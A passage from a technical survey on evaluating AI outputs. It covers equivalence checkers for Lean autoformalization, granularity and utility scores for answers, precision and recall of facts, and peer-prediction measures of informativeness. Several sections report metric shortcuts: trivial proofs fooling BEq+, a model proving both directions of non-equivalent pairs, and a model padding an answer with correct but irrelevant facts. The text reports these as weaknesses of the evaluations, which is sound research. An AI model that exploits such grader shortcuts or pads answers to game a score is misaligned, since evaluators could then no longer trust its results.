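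Bare implication therefore distinguishes two statements only when the prover cannot settle them on their own. A stronger prover finds more of the real relationships between statements, but it also more often settles one statement without using the other, which makes its verdicts less informative.

### Limiting which proofs count

One remedy is to accept only proofs that turn one statement into the other. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, developed BEq+ to grade AI translations of mathematics into Lean against a trusted translation. It allows only a fixed sequence of proof strategies in each direction:

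1. Prove the goal immediately from the assumed statement, without using other library theorems.
2. Match the goal's conclusion with that of the assumed statement, then use standard simplification commands to prove whatever remains.
3. Derive the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, then try to reach the goal from it.

Poiroux and colleagues tested this on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs, each containing a reference and a model-written candidate. People labelled 1,142 of the candidates as faithful to the original English. BEq+ identified 48.3% of these, compared with 30.9% for the first strategy alone.

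The simplification commands can still prove a goal without using the assumed statement. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) describes a case in which the reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The candidate is only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. BEq+ nevertheless accepted the pair as equivalent. In the direction from the candidate to the reference, the proof script names the candidate, but the finished proof never uses it and relies on a library theorem about metric spaces instead.

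This failure matters for informativeness because it gives a nearly empty statement the same grade as a substantial one. *AIProver* (2026) reports a related problem in which BEq+ can accept a special case of an easily proved theorem as equivalent to the whole theorem.

*SemantEq* defines the permitted steps before any prover runs. Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other:

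- **Logical rearrangement**, such as reordering the parts of an "and".
- **Rewriting** with a library theorem that says two expressions are equal or two conditions hold together.
- **Changing variables**, such as applying a claim about all numbers to a particular number.
- **Weakening**, such as dropping one part of an "and", or replacing a named object with "some object".

For instance, a competition problem asks for a proof about the average of 90 trigonometric terms. One version divides the sum by 90 and another divides each term by 90. Two library equations turn one into the other, so comparing them doesn't require proving the trigonometric identity. By contrast, the method rejects "the square root of 2 is irrational, and 2 + 2 = 4" as a version of "the square root of 2 is irrational", because the added claim has its own proof.

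Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues assume that two expressions have similar meanings when the library equates them. They acknowledge a gap in the definition, because many library equations hold only under certain conditions, and proving those conditions can bring in outside content. Their programs therefore also check whether each part of the finished proof uses the assumed statement.

ACE, an evaluator built by Yu and colleagues, compares the structure of the statements instead. It matches the variables of one statement with those of the other, then tries to prove that the premises are equivalent and, separately, that the conclusions are. If there are no premises, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality. This test is strict enough to treat *a* < *b* and *a* + 1 < *b* + 1 as different, because the expressions on each side differ. ACE reports "inequivalent" only after ruling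 out every permitted matching, and "inconclusive" if its proof search leaves a matching unresolved.

These rules should separate the Navier–Stokes statements again. In *SemantEq*, weakening replaces "a force of zero" with "some force", but none of the four steps is meant to turn an unknown force into zero. ACE should report the statements as inequivalent because the force in one has no counterpart in the other, but it would not report which is stronger.

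### Results on ProofNetVerif

Before testing ACE, Yu and colleagues reviewed the pairs that ProofNetVerif labels equivalent. They agreed with the label for 787 pairs and disputed it for 340. They left the 2,236 pairs labelled inequivalent as they were. Each verdict column below gives the percentage of agreed / disputed / inequivalent pairs that received that verdict.

| Evaluator and prover | Judged equivalent | Judged inequivalent | Inconclusive |
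|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, Aesop | 56.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 31.8 / 81.8 / 88.9 | 11.7 / 17.9 / 11.0 |
| ACE, Aristotle | 56.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 31.8 / 81.8 / 88.8 | 11.6 / 17.9 / 11.0 |
| ACE, GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 31.9 / 83.2 / 90.2 | 9.5 / 16.5 / 9.7 |
| BEq+, default | 60.7 / 2.4 / 0.1 | 39.3 / 97.6 / 99.9 | None |
| BEq+, Aesop | 59.0 / 1.8 / 0.2 | 41.0 / 98.2 / 99.8 | None |
| BEq+, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9 / 4.4 / 0.7 | 31.1 / 95.6 / 99.3 | None |
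| LeanScorer, GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4 / 43.8 / 5.1 | 18.6 / 56.2 / 94.9 | None |

Aesop is a conventional proof searcher, while Aristotle and GPT-5.6 Luna are AI systems. LeanScorer is a model judge that compares the candidate with the English without using a reference. BEq+ has no "inconclusive" verdict, so its "inequivalent" means only that it found no proof.

BEq+ wrongly accepted more inequivalent pairs with stronger provers: 2 with its default strategies, 4 with Aesop and 16 with GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna also correctly accepted about 65 more pairs than the default, so it might still be worth using on this benchmark. Many of the wrong candidates are probably false or hard to prove, which would block the shortcut.

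To isolate the shortcut, Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, such as "*n* × 1 = *n*" for whole numbers and "*s* = *s*" for strings of text. BEq+ accepted 94–96% of them, LeanScorer accepted 4%, and ACE accepted none. LeanScorer did worse on 50 pairs in which a small edit had changed the meaning, accepting 42%. ACE again accepted none, though its results were inconclusive for 26%.

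ACE is so strict that it certified almost a third of the agreed equivalent pairs as inequivalent, including one in which the candidate only replaced a named property with its definition. A pair certified as inequivalent therefore fails ACE's criterion, but its statements may still have the same content.

The review also favours ACE somewhat, because the reasons for disputing pairs were close to ACE's rules. In one disputed pair, both theorems state that 8 divides *n*² − 1 for every odd *n*, but *n* is a natural number in one and an integer in the other. Under the original labels, ACE with Aesop accepts about 40% of equivalent pairs and default BEq+ about 43%.

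Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used 1,303 pairs from the benchmark's test portion. Under the original labels, their search program accepted 51.4% of the 471 equivalent pairs and none of the 832 others, while BEq+ accepted 48.8% of the equivalent pairs and 8 of the others. They then relabelled 102 of the equivalent pairs as non-equivalent, which raised the acceptance rates for equivalent pairs to 65.6% for their program and 61.8% for BEq+. On a slightly larger set, almost nine times as much computing time added at most three accepted pairs, so the search was limited by the kinds of step it could take.

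They next had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the proofs, and a second program audited them. This experiment used 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones.

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs certified in one direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 (60.2%) | 2 | 26 |
| *SemantEq* search | 266 (65.4%) | 0 | 34 |
| Model proofs after audit, best prompt | 330 (81.1%) | 0 | 67 |

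When prompts asked only for proofs that Lean would accept, the model proved both directions for 43 or 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, depending on the prompt. The audit rejected all these pairs. A stronger prover can therefore help if a separate program determines which proofs count.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 102 relabelled pairs, 88 were reviewed because no configuration of the search had accepted them and the audit had certified at most one direction. If the audit had wrongly certified both directions of a pair, the pair would probably have kept its "equivalent" label and counted as a success. A better test would be to run the model on the 832 pairs that people had independently labelled inequivalent.

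### What the reference contributes

BEq+, *SemantEq* and ACE all compare a candidate with a trusted reference. If the reference is wrong, a candidate with the same mistake passes. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in published Lean versions of ProofNet, the benchmark these pairs are based on.

Even a correct reference may be more or less general than the original question. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most an upper bound. The textbook considers only ordered sets in which any two elements are comparable. The reference is more general because it also covers partial orders, where some elements may not be comparable. A candidate restricted to the textbook's case is faithful to the exercise, but *SemantEq* counts it as non-equivalent because it is less general than the reference.

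Keeping the two directions separate preserves some of this information. In *AIProver*, a candidate that is provably weaker or stronger than the reference earns half credit during training, while BEq+ would give it the same verdict as an unrelated statement. ShadowBench, which Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues also discuss, replaces the single reference with several auxiliary statements. A candidate must imply each of them, and together they must imply the candidate. But a model has to draft these statements for every new problem, and experts have to review them.

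### When there are only candidates

Provers can also compare candidates with each other and sort them into clusters ordered by strength, as in the entailment graph for AWS rules. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, which gives 90 implications to try to prove. The order is partial because some pairs have no proof in either direction. With *SemantEq*'s rules, this order can remain even after mathematicians have proved every candidate.

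The order does not show which level someone intended. The unforced Navier–Stokes statement is stronger, but the official prize problem includes alternatives that allow a smooth force, and OpenAI's manuscript addresses those. For Erdős problem 124, specialists cared more about the harder version. So always choosing the strongest candidate, or always the weakest, would sometimes select the wrong statement.

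The top and bottom of the order are especially unreliable under bare implication. A false candidate implies everything, so it appears at the top. A candidate with contradictory premises is vacuously true, so everything implies it and it appears at the bottom. A prover can look for both faults without a reference by trying to disprove the candidate and trying to derive 0 = 1 from its premises. But discarding false candidates is not always right. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), reviewers accepted a literal translation of a statement that is false as written, and rejected one that added the missing condition.

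Clustering can work on a large scale. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) describes a tool that puts statements into a standard form and groups those that match. Without a reference answer, it found 7,525 groups of duplicates among 286,264 statements from Lean's libraries. Statements from research mathematics are harder to cluster because candidates often define their own objects. *Fyan* (2026) gives an example in which two definitions of the same kind of neural network, one using affine maps and the other using matrices and biases, prevented BEq+ from matching reasonable statements.

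The most direct evidence on choosing among candidates comes from Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*. They had models write ten formal versions of each problem for Isabelle, another proof assistant, and chose one from the largest cluster. Their method compared premises with premises and conclusions with conclusions, as ACE does. The table shows how often the chosen version was correct when GPT-4 wrote the candidates.

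| Basis for the choice | MATH (400 problems) | miniF2F (488 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own ranking | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Whether a prover can prove the candidate | 24.5% | 24.6% |
| Largest cluster | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Largest cluster and similarity after translation back into English | 45.3% | 43.6% |

Choosing candidates that a prover could prove did worst, so validity was clearly a poor guide to meaning here. The gain from clustering is more convincing on MATH than on miniF2F because people graded the MATH answers. On miniF2F, provers graded the answers by testing equivalence with a reference, so the same kind of proof search both selected and scored them.

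Clusters can also contain trivial statements. In one example, the correct statement is that if *x* = 2/3 and *y* = 6, then *xy* = 4. The method can count this as equivalent to "4 = 4", which no longer expresses the problem. Translating the candidates back into English helps to catch such cases. Better provers raised the number of equivalences found per problem only from 2.13 to 2.33, and accuracy hardly changed.

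Poiroux and colleagues also found that models often write a correct version among many attempts, and they called identifying it the main bottleneck. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Newer models should write more correct candidates, but the largest cluster could still come from the same misreading repeated across attempts.

Neither study used the order of strength to choose among candidates. Acar and Goldweber did this for AWS rules, and choosing by their graph gave a different candidate than a majority vote for 67 of 152 statements. For theorems, a mathematician could replace their model oracle and, without reading Lean, answer questions such as whether a blow-up must occur with no outside force.

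## Rating how specific a natural-language answer is

No prover can compare two answers in plain English, but some pairs are still easy to order by how specific they are. Anything that happened "in 1969" also happened "in the twentieth century", so the first answer entails the second and is more specific. If both are true, a fact checker accepts both, much as a verifier accepts both a strong postcondition and a weak one.

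In the psychology paper *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A coarse estimate is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. They examined this trade-off in three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. In a follow-up, Yaniv and Foster (1997) argued that anyone evaluating an estimate should consider the person who has to use it as well as the person who makes it.

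Someone with moderate knowledge can usually find a level of detail that is both informative and likely to be correct. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied people who knew too little to find one. These participants often gave a more precise answer than their confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, they could choose that instead.

A reader can tell from the text alone that "in 1969" is more specific than "in the twentieth century", but not whether 1969 is the right year or whether the person who asked needs to know the year.

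### A score for dates and places

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, turn the level of detail, or *granularity*, into a number. They compare the uncertainty before an answer with the uncertainty that remains after it:

G = log(prior ÷ remaining) / log(prior ÷ finest)

For dates, uncertainty is the width of an interval in years. The prior is 1,000 years, so an answer that gives only the millennium scores 0. The finest level is one day, or 1/365 of a year, which makes the denominator log(365,000), or 12.808 with natural logarithms. The scores are then:

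- **Century:** log(1,000 ÷ 100) / 12.808 = 2.303 / 12.808 = 0.180
- **Decade:** log(1,000 ÷ 10) / 12.808 = 4.605 / 12.808 = 0.360
- **Year:** log(1,000 ÷ 1) / 12.808 = 6.908 / 12.808 = 0.539

The score is the measure in bits from the opening section, rescaled so that an exact day scores 1. A month scores 0.733. Each tenfold narrowing adds the same amount to the score, so "in 1969" scores three times as much as "in the twentieth century".

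The result depends on the choice of prior. For someone who already knows the century, a prior of 100 years would be more appropriate. "In the twentieth century" would then score 0 and "in 1969" would score 0.44.

Places have no natural width, so Ellinger and Groh count cities. Their prior is the 1,092 cities in their data on the births and deaths of prominent people. Naming the correct continent leaves a geometric average of 307 cities and scores 0.181. Naming the country leaves 32 and scores 0.505, naming the region leaves about 4 and scores 0.796, and naming the city scores 1. Because the counts are averages, every correct country scores 0.505, however many of these cities it contains.

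Calculating G takes only the answer, a calendar and a database of which places contain which. Ellinger and Groh then add correctness to get the *utility* of an answer:

- G if the answer is correct at the level it states
- 0 if there is no answer, such as "I don't know"
- −1 if the answer is wrong, however vague it is

This second step does need a reference, and it uses the public database Wikidata. Gaps in Wikidata affect the score, since a correct answer that is more precise than the database entry counts as wrong.

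The penalty discourages guessing. A model that is certain of the year scores 0.539 by stating only the year. An exact date scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so giving one has a higher expected score only if the model is more than about 77% sure of it.

The scoring mishandles answers that name alternatives. "York or Bath" rules out all but two of the 1,092 cities, so by the formula it should score about 0.90. Ellinger and Groh's software cannot place such an answer in its hierarchy, so under their rules it scores −1 even if one of the two cities is correct.

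### Training models to match detail to confidence

To teach models when to be vague, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers from a model for each question and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. If the answers give different birthdays for Einstein but all imply 1879, the model learns to answer "1879". If the answers share nothing, the model learns to say "I don't know". The training uses correct answers only in a smaller part, which has 5% of the weight and tests which levels of detail in a known answer the model can tell apart from wrong alternatives.

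The table gives average utility on test questions about people absent from the training data. The "best single level" column gives the result of cutting every answer from the original model back to the same level, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh chose that level afterwards to maximise the test score, so it is a demanding comparison.

| Model | Dates: original | Dates: trained | Dates: best single level | Places: original | Places: trained | Places: best single level |
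|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.34 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 | −0.19 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Training helped the three smaller models in both domains. For Gemma, the largest, cutting every date back to the year worked better than training.

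Accuracy alone would have favored cutting every date back to the century. The smallest model was then right 87% of the time, compared with 56% after training, but its average utility was the same because its correct answers gave very little information.

The gains for places depend on the size of the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, all four models would score lower after training than before. The clearest case is Ministral, whose wrong answers fell from about 56% to 6%, but whose correct answers also fell, from 44% to 32%. It gave no answer to the remaining 62% of questions. By my calculation, training improved its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least two-thirds of the credit for a fully specific correct answer. Whether a penalty that large is reasonable depends on the use, since a wrong birthplace does more harm in a legal document than in a pub quiz.

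A model's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong, just as programs that share a fault can. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers implied that he was born in 1898, so the trained model dropped the day and month and kept the wrong year.

### Answers with no fixed levels

Dates and places fit into existing hierarchies, but most answers do not. When asked who wrote the *Henriade*, one trained model replied "a French author". This is true, since Voltaire wrote it, but there is no existing hierarchy for measuring how specific the answer is.

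*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) measures how specific a sentence is. A language model places each phrase in a space where general concepts lie near the centre and specific ones lie further out. A second model converts each phrase's position into a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific phrases, and the software averages the scores of the phrases in a sentence. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A skateboarder was born in the United States" scores 75.

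Granuscore can be applied without a reference answer. Its developers tested it on lists of answers to the same question, ordered from most to least specific. It put 89.0% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81.6% for the model judge GPT-4.1 mini. The judge often gave several answers the same level, which made it worse at recovering the order of a whole list (58.2% against 74.4%).

However, the average doesn't depend on the question. The last two Tony Hawk sentences are equally specific about the place, which is all that matters to someone who asked where he was born, but their scores differ by 20 points.

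Longer answers also tend to look more specific. In four collections of sentences that people had rated for specificity, the ratings correlated with word count at 0.45 to 0.68. Some of this is legitimate, because extra words can add facts. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" says more than "The skateboarder won the competition", although it describes the skateboarder no more precisely. But a longer answer can also contain more padding.

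Ellinger and Groh compared several measures with human judgment on pairs of answers, one from an original model and one from its trained version. Two annotators first decided independently which answer was more specific, if either was, and agreed on 68% of 200 pairs. They then settled their differences by discussion. For the 162 pairs that they could put in order or call equal, the measures matched their final verdict this often:

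| Measure | Agreement with people | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Granuscore | 58.0% | 0.26 |
| Word count | 64.2% | 0.38 |
| Granuscore and word count | 69.8% | 0.48 |
| Model judge (GPT-6 Luna) | 75.3% | 0.57 |

Counting words therefore worked better than the purpose-built measure, though it had done no better than chance on the ordered lists above. The judge, which was prompted to ignore length and factual correctness, did best. Since people disagreed on almost a third of pairs, there may not be much room for improvement.

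According to the judge, all four trained models became vaguer more often on questions where the original model had been less confident. This held on all three sets of general questions that Ellinger and Groh tried.

However, being vague at the right time does not make an answer useful. A reply that is always true but almost empty does well under any rule that puts avoiding errors first. Ellinger and Groh also compared the models with stock replies such as "It was written by an author", under a rule that prefers a correct answer to a wrong one and, if both are correct, the more specific one. The stock replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Against the trained Qwen model, they won 48% of comparisons and lost 33%.

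### Asking for a level of factuality

A user could state how reliable an answer has to be instead of leaving the trade-off to the model. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with short biographies. They added an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident" and checked what share of the facts in each answer Wikipedia supported.

They also trained a model to follow the instruction. For each training question, they split the model's answer into separate facts and asked the model whether each was true. They then removed the facts it rated least likely to be true until the rest met the target. The table shows how often answers about 183 other people reached the target.

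| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Unlike the instruction alone, training helped, but more than three-quarters of answers still missed each target. The model in this experiment, Mistral-7B, is old and small, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

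Oddly, the trained model met the strictest target most often, probably because it wrote less when asked for certainty. If each fact has an independent 90% chance of being right, an answer with one fact is entirely correct 90% of the time, but an answer with 20 facts is entirely correct only 12% of the time.

Gong and colleagues define informativeness in two ways. Their introduction describes it as the number of verified facts relative to the answer's length, but their formal definition counts all facts, "whether correct or not", so a model could raise its score by making things up. They report that training made answers more informative at the same level of factuality, but under the formal definition, some of the additional facts may be false.

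### Counting the facts in long answers

*Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. It does not depend on how many claims there are, so evaluators often pair it with a count. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Recall@K, which is the number of supported facts divided by a target K, capped at 1. It combines precision and Recall@K in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

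Suppose one answer makes 8 claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 24 are supported:

| | Precision | Recall@32 | F1 with K = 32 | Recall@8 | F1 with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 100% | 25% | 0.40 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Long answer | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.75 |

The long answer scores higher than the short one if the user wants 32 facts, and lower if the user wants 8. An evaluator can't tell from either text how many facts the user wants. Some evaluators set this number, K, to the median number of claims that models make on a benchmark. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* criticises this choice as "semi-arbitrary" and reports the plain number of supported facts instead.

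A plain count includes the kind of padding described in the opening section. In an early experiment from the same paper, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Its precision and count were both high.

Training for precision alone often makes answers less informative, as with the fact-checked answers in the opening section. Li and colleagues trained a model with a truthfulness reward and smaller rewards for style, format and length. On LongWiki, a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia articles, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%. Recall@32, which counts up to 32 supported facts per answer, fell from 66.1% to 36.9%, or from about 21 supported facts to 12.

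On two other benchmarks, recall hardly changed, but a model judge chose the trained model's answers over the original model's only 36.8% and 15.3% of the time. When Li and colleagues also rewarded the model for covering a checklist of verified facts, precision on LongWiki rose to 55.2% and recall rose slightly, to 68.1%.

The effect varies with the training method. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, training a model to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% and cut the number of supported facts from 23.5 to 17.5. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only precision, described in the opening section, raised the number of supported facts to 30.0, but the answers became less relevant.

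Rewarding coverage alone has the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that an answer can contain every element on a grader's list and still be full of low-quality material. It proposes a reward that combines coverage with the share of statements that are both correct and necessary. Someone must decide what the asker needs, both to write the list and to judge which statements are necessary.

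### Rating which facts matter

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, try to automate that decision. For each question, their system retrieves documents from Wikipedia or a search engine, extracts separate facts and removes duplicates. A model judge then gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5:

- **Relevance:** from "completely unrelated" to a fact that directly answers the question
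- **Salience:** from a trivial detail to one whose omission would seriously harm the answer

The system rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds them to get each fact's weight. *Importance-weighted recall* is the total weight of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the facts.

Suppose the question is who Neil Armstrong was, and the judge rates three facts. "He was the first person to walk on the Moon" gets 5 and 5, for a weight of 2. "He commanded Apollo 11" gets 4 and 4, for a weight of 1.5. "He studied at Purdue University" gets 3 and 2, for a weight of 0.75. An answer that mentions only the Moon walk scores 2 / 4.25, or 47%, and one that mentions only Purdue scores 18%. Without weights, both would score 33%.

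This measure also penalises vagueness, because an answer covers a fact only by stating or clearly implying it. If the retrieved fact is that Armstrong walked on the Moon in 1969, an answer of "in the twentieth century" does not cover it.

Jafari and colleagues do not report how well the judge's ratings agree with people's. The salience and relevance ratings may also overlap more than intended. The paper describes salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but under the prompt the judge rates how important the fact is for answering the question, which is close to relevance. They extract the facts with a prompt for "something unusual about the topic" that discourages general statements, so the list may favour details that a good short answer would leave out.

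That could partly explain the low scores. On biographies, the best of the six models tested covered only 10.9% of the facts, without weighting. The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true for biographies, but on LongFact, a benchmark of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o mini, for example, had a recall of 42.6% and a precision of 38.6%.

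The choice of documents also affects precision, because a claim that the retrieved documents do not mention counts as unsupported even if it is true. Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8.0% on the biography questions in this study and 25.9% on those in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Both studies used 183 prompts from the same benchmark, but this one took its evidence from Wikipedia and the other from web searches.

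Nobody has to write a model answer for this method, but the retrieved facts serve as one. That works for a question about Neil Armstrong because people have already written down the relevant facts. For a question that nobody has answered yet, a search can return only background, and an answer that repeats the background would score better than one that contains the discovery.

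## Scoring texts by what they reveal about each other

*Peer prediction* can be used when no document contains the facts that a good answer should cover, but two sources have examined the same thing, such as two reviewers who read the same paper or two models that attempted the same problem. It scores each source by how much its report helps predict the other's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 to encourage honest feedback when nobody can check it.

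Peer prediction gives a report credit only for what it reveals beyond what one could have guessed without it. Counting how often two sources agree would not be enough, because if most products are good, lazy reviewers who call everything good will usually agree with everyone.

Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, require two things of any such measure:

- Degrading a report cannot raise its expected score, whether the source alters it at random, merges categories or withholds part of it.
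- Unrelated reports score zero.

The rule about degrading is called the *data processing inequality*. It makes peer prediction relevant to informativeness because making an answer vaguer often raises its accuracy but cannot raise this score.

### Two reviewers and a determinant

Suppose reviewers A and B each rate the same papers "good" or "bad", with these joint probabilities:

| | B: good | B: bad |
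|---|---|---|
| **A: good** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **A: bad** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The determinant of this table is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. It would be zero if A's verdicts revealed nothing about B's. Now suppose A stops reporting honestly:

- **A always says "good".** The top row becomes 0.5 and 0.5 and the bottom row becomes 0 and 0, so the determinant is 0.
- **A flips a random quarter of the verdicts.** The two probabilities of agreement fall to 0.325 and the other two rise to 0.175. The determinant is 0.325² − 0.175² = 0.075.

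A reporting strategy can be written as a table that gives the probability of each report for each honest verdict. Applying the strategy multiplies the original determinant by this table's determinant, whose absolute value is at most 1. If the strategy flips a quarter of the verdicts, the table's determinant is 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5, so the score halves.

If A reverses every verdict, the determinant becomes −0.15. Yuqing Kong introduced the version that an evaluator can use for payments, which squares the determinant. Aznag and colleagues multiply the square by 16 so that the maximum is 1. On average, honest reporting then earns 0.36, flipping a quarter of the verdicts earns 0.09, always saying "good" earns 0, and reversing every verdict also earns 0.36. Giving reversed verdicts the same score as honest ones is reasonable for a measure of information, since a reader who knows that A says the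 opposite learns just as much. However, a high score therefore does not establish that a report is true.

### The minimum number of reports

The evaluator does not know the probabilities in the table and sees only a sample of paired reports. A payment rule is *unbiased* if its average payment equals the measure whatever the true probabilities are. If the rule is unbiased, the guarantee against degrading reports also applies to the average payment.

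Aznag and colleagues proved that, for a fixed sample of three or fewer pairs, the only measure with an unbiased rule is one that is always zero. For good-or-bad reports, this is because the average payment from *k* pairs is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the table's probabilities. Any polynomial that meets both requirements must be a multiple of the squared determinant, which has degree four. With four or five pairs, the squared determinant is the only possible measure, apart from scaling.

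For four papers, the unbiased rule with the least variable payments is:

- 8/3 if the reviewers agree on two good and two bad papers, or disagree on all four, twice in each direction
- −4/3 if each of the four combinations occurs once
- 0 otherwise

The honest reviewers above would average 0.36 under this rule but score 0 about 81% of the time. A reviewer who always says "good" scores 0 every time, so one set of four papers is rarely enough to tell the two kinds of reviewer apart.

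Aznag and colleagues cite a follow-up by Kong showing that reports with *n* categories need at least 2*n* pairs, so a five-point scale needs at least ten. The determinant is also less useful on finer scales, because it can be zero even when the reports share information. For example, it is always zero if one reviewer never uses the middle grade of a three-point scale.

A rule that lets the number of pairs vary can work with an average of three pairs, using a different measure. However, a reviewer who understands the rule can sometimes prolong the questioning to increase the payment.

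These rules work by counting how often each combination of reports occurs. Two long reviews will almost never be identical, so counting is useless for free text. Evaluators instead have a language model estimate how much two texts reveal about each other, which makes the guarantee approximate.

### Estimating shared information from probabilities

The usual quantity is *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how much reading one text raises the probability of another:

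log P(second text | first text) − log P(second text)

*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives an example from a word-association experiment. Of the people who saw "shove", 94% responded "push", which made up 0.05% of responses overall. The pointwise mutual information of the two words is the natural logarithm of 0.94/0.0005, or 7.54. Averaging this value over many pairs gives the mutual information between two sources.

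Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, used this idea to score AI-written reviews of scientific papers. They compare each one with a human review of the same paper, which does not have to be a good review. Their measure, GEM, has four steps:

1. A model rewrites both reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing earns less credit.
2. A language model reads the AI review and calculates the probability of the human review, one word or word fragment at a time.
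3. It repeats the calculation without the AI review.
4. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over many papers.

A variant, GEM-S, also supplies the paper's abstract in both calculations. A review then earns little for repeating what the paper is about.

On a set of reviews that people had rated, GEM scores had a correlation with the ratings that was competitive with GPT-4o's direct grades. GEM scores also fell significantly under every type of degradation that Xu and colleagues applied to the reviews. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's grades but not the GEM scores. On papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones from the same family.

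Xu and colleagues proved that reports that are a noisier version of another reviewer's cannot score much higher than the originals, provided that the model's probability estimates are accurate. That condition is hard to meet. Woodrow and Piech prompted models for such probabilities and compared the results with values from three human datasets. The best rank correlation was 0.78. On two of the datasets, the main difficulty was estimating how common each response was overall. For the word associations, ranking pairs by the true rarity of the response alone would have given a correlation of 0.86.

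### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a model whether two texts seem to come from the same source, instead of using numerical probabilities. Real pairs are responses to the same document, and shuffled pairs are responses to different documents. The score is the share of real pairs that the model classifies correctly, plus the same share for shuffled pairs, minus 1. A model that correctly classifies 90% of real pairs and 80% of shuffled ones would score 0.7, and guessing would score 0 on average.

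Their experiment covered ten tasks: two in translation, seven in summarisation and one in peer review. For each task, GPT-4o mini followed about 30 different instructions. Some were to do the task faithfully or change only the style, and others were to distort the content or make little effort. The same model then served as the same-source critic and, for comparison, as an ordinary model judge that chose the better of two responses.

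The table shows the gap between the average scores of good and bad responses, in standard deviations, for five of the tasks. A negative number means the bad responses scored higher.

| Task | Same-source critic | Judge with the source document | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book translation | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| Summaries of medical papers | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Summaries of Reddit stories | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
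| Very short news summaries (XSum) | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| Reviews of ICLR papers | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

The critic, which did not see the source document, beat the judge without the document on all ten tasks and the judge with the document on eight.

These are averages over many comparisons, and individual scores are much less reliable. Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair with one faithful and one bad response, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. With the critic, it happened 70–77% of the time on translation and summarisation but only 54% on peer review.

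They then altered the summaries of Reddit stories in four ways that didn't change the content. They changed the case of letters at regular intervals, inserted short tags, added a string of Xs, or inserted markers throughout the text. The critic's success rate fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. The rate for the judge with the source document fell as low as 54%, and the rate for the judge without it stayed near chance.

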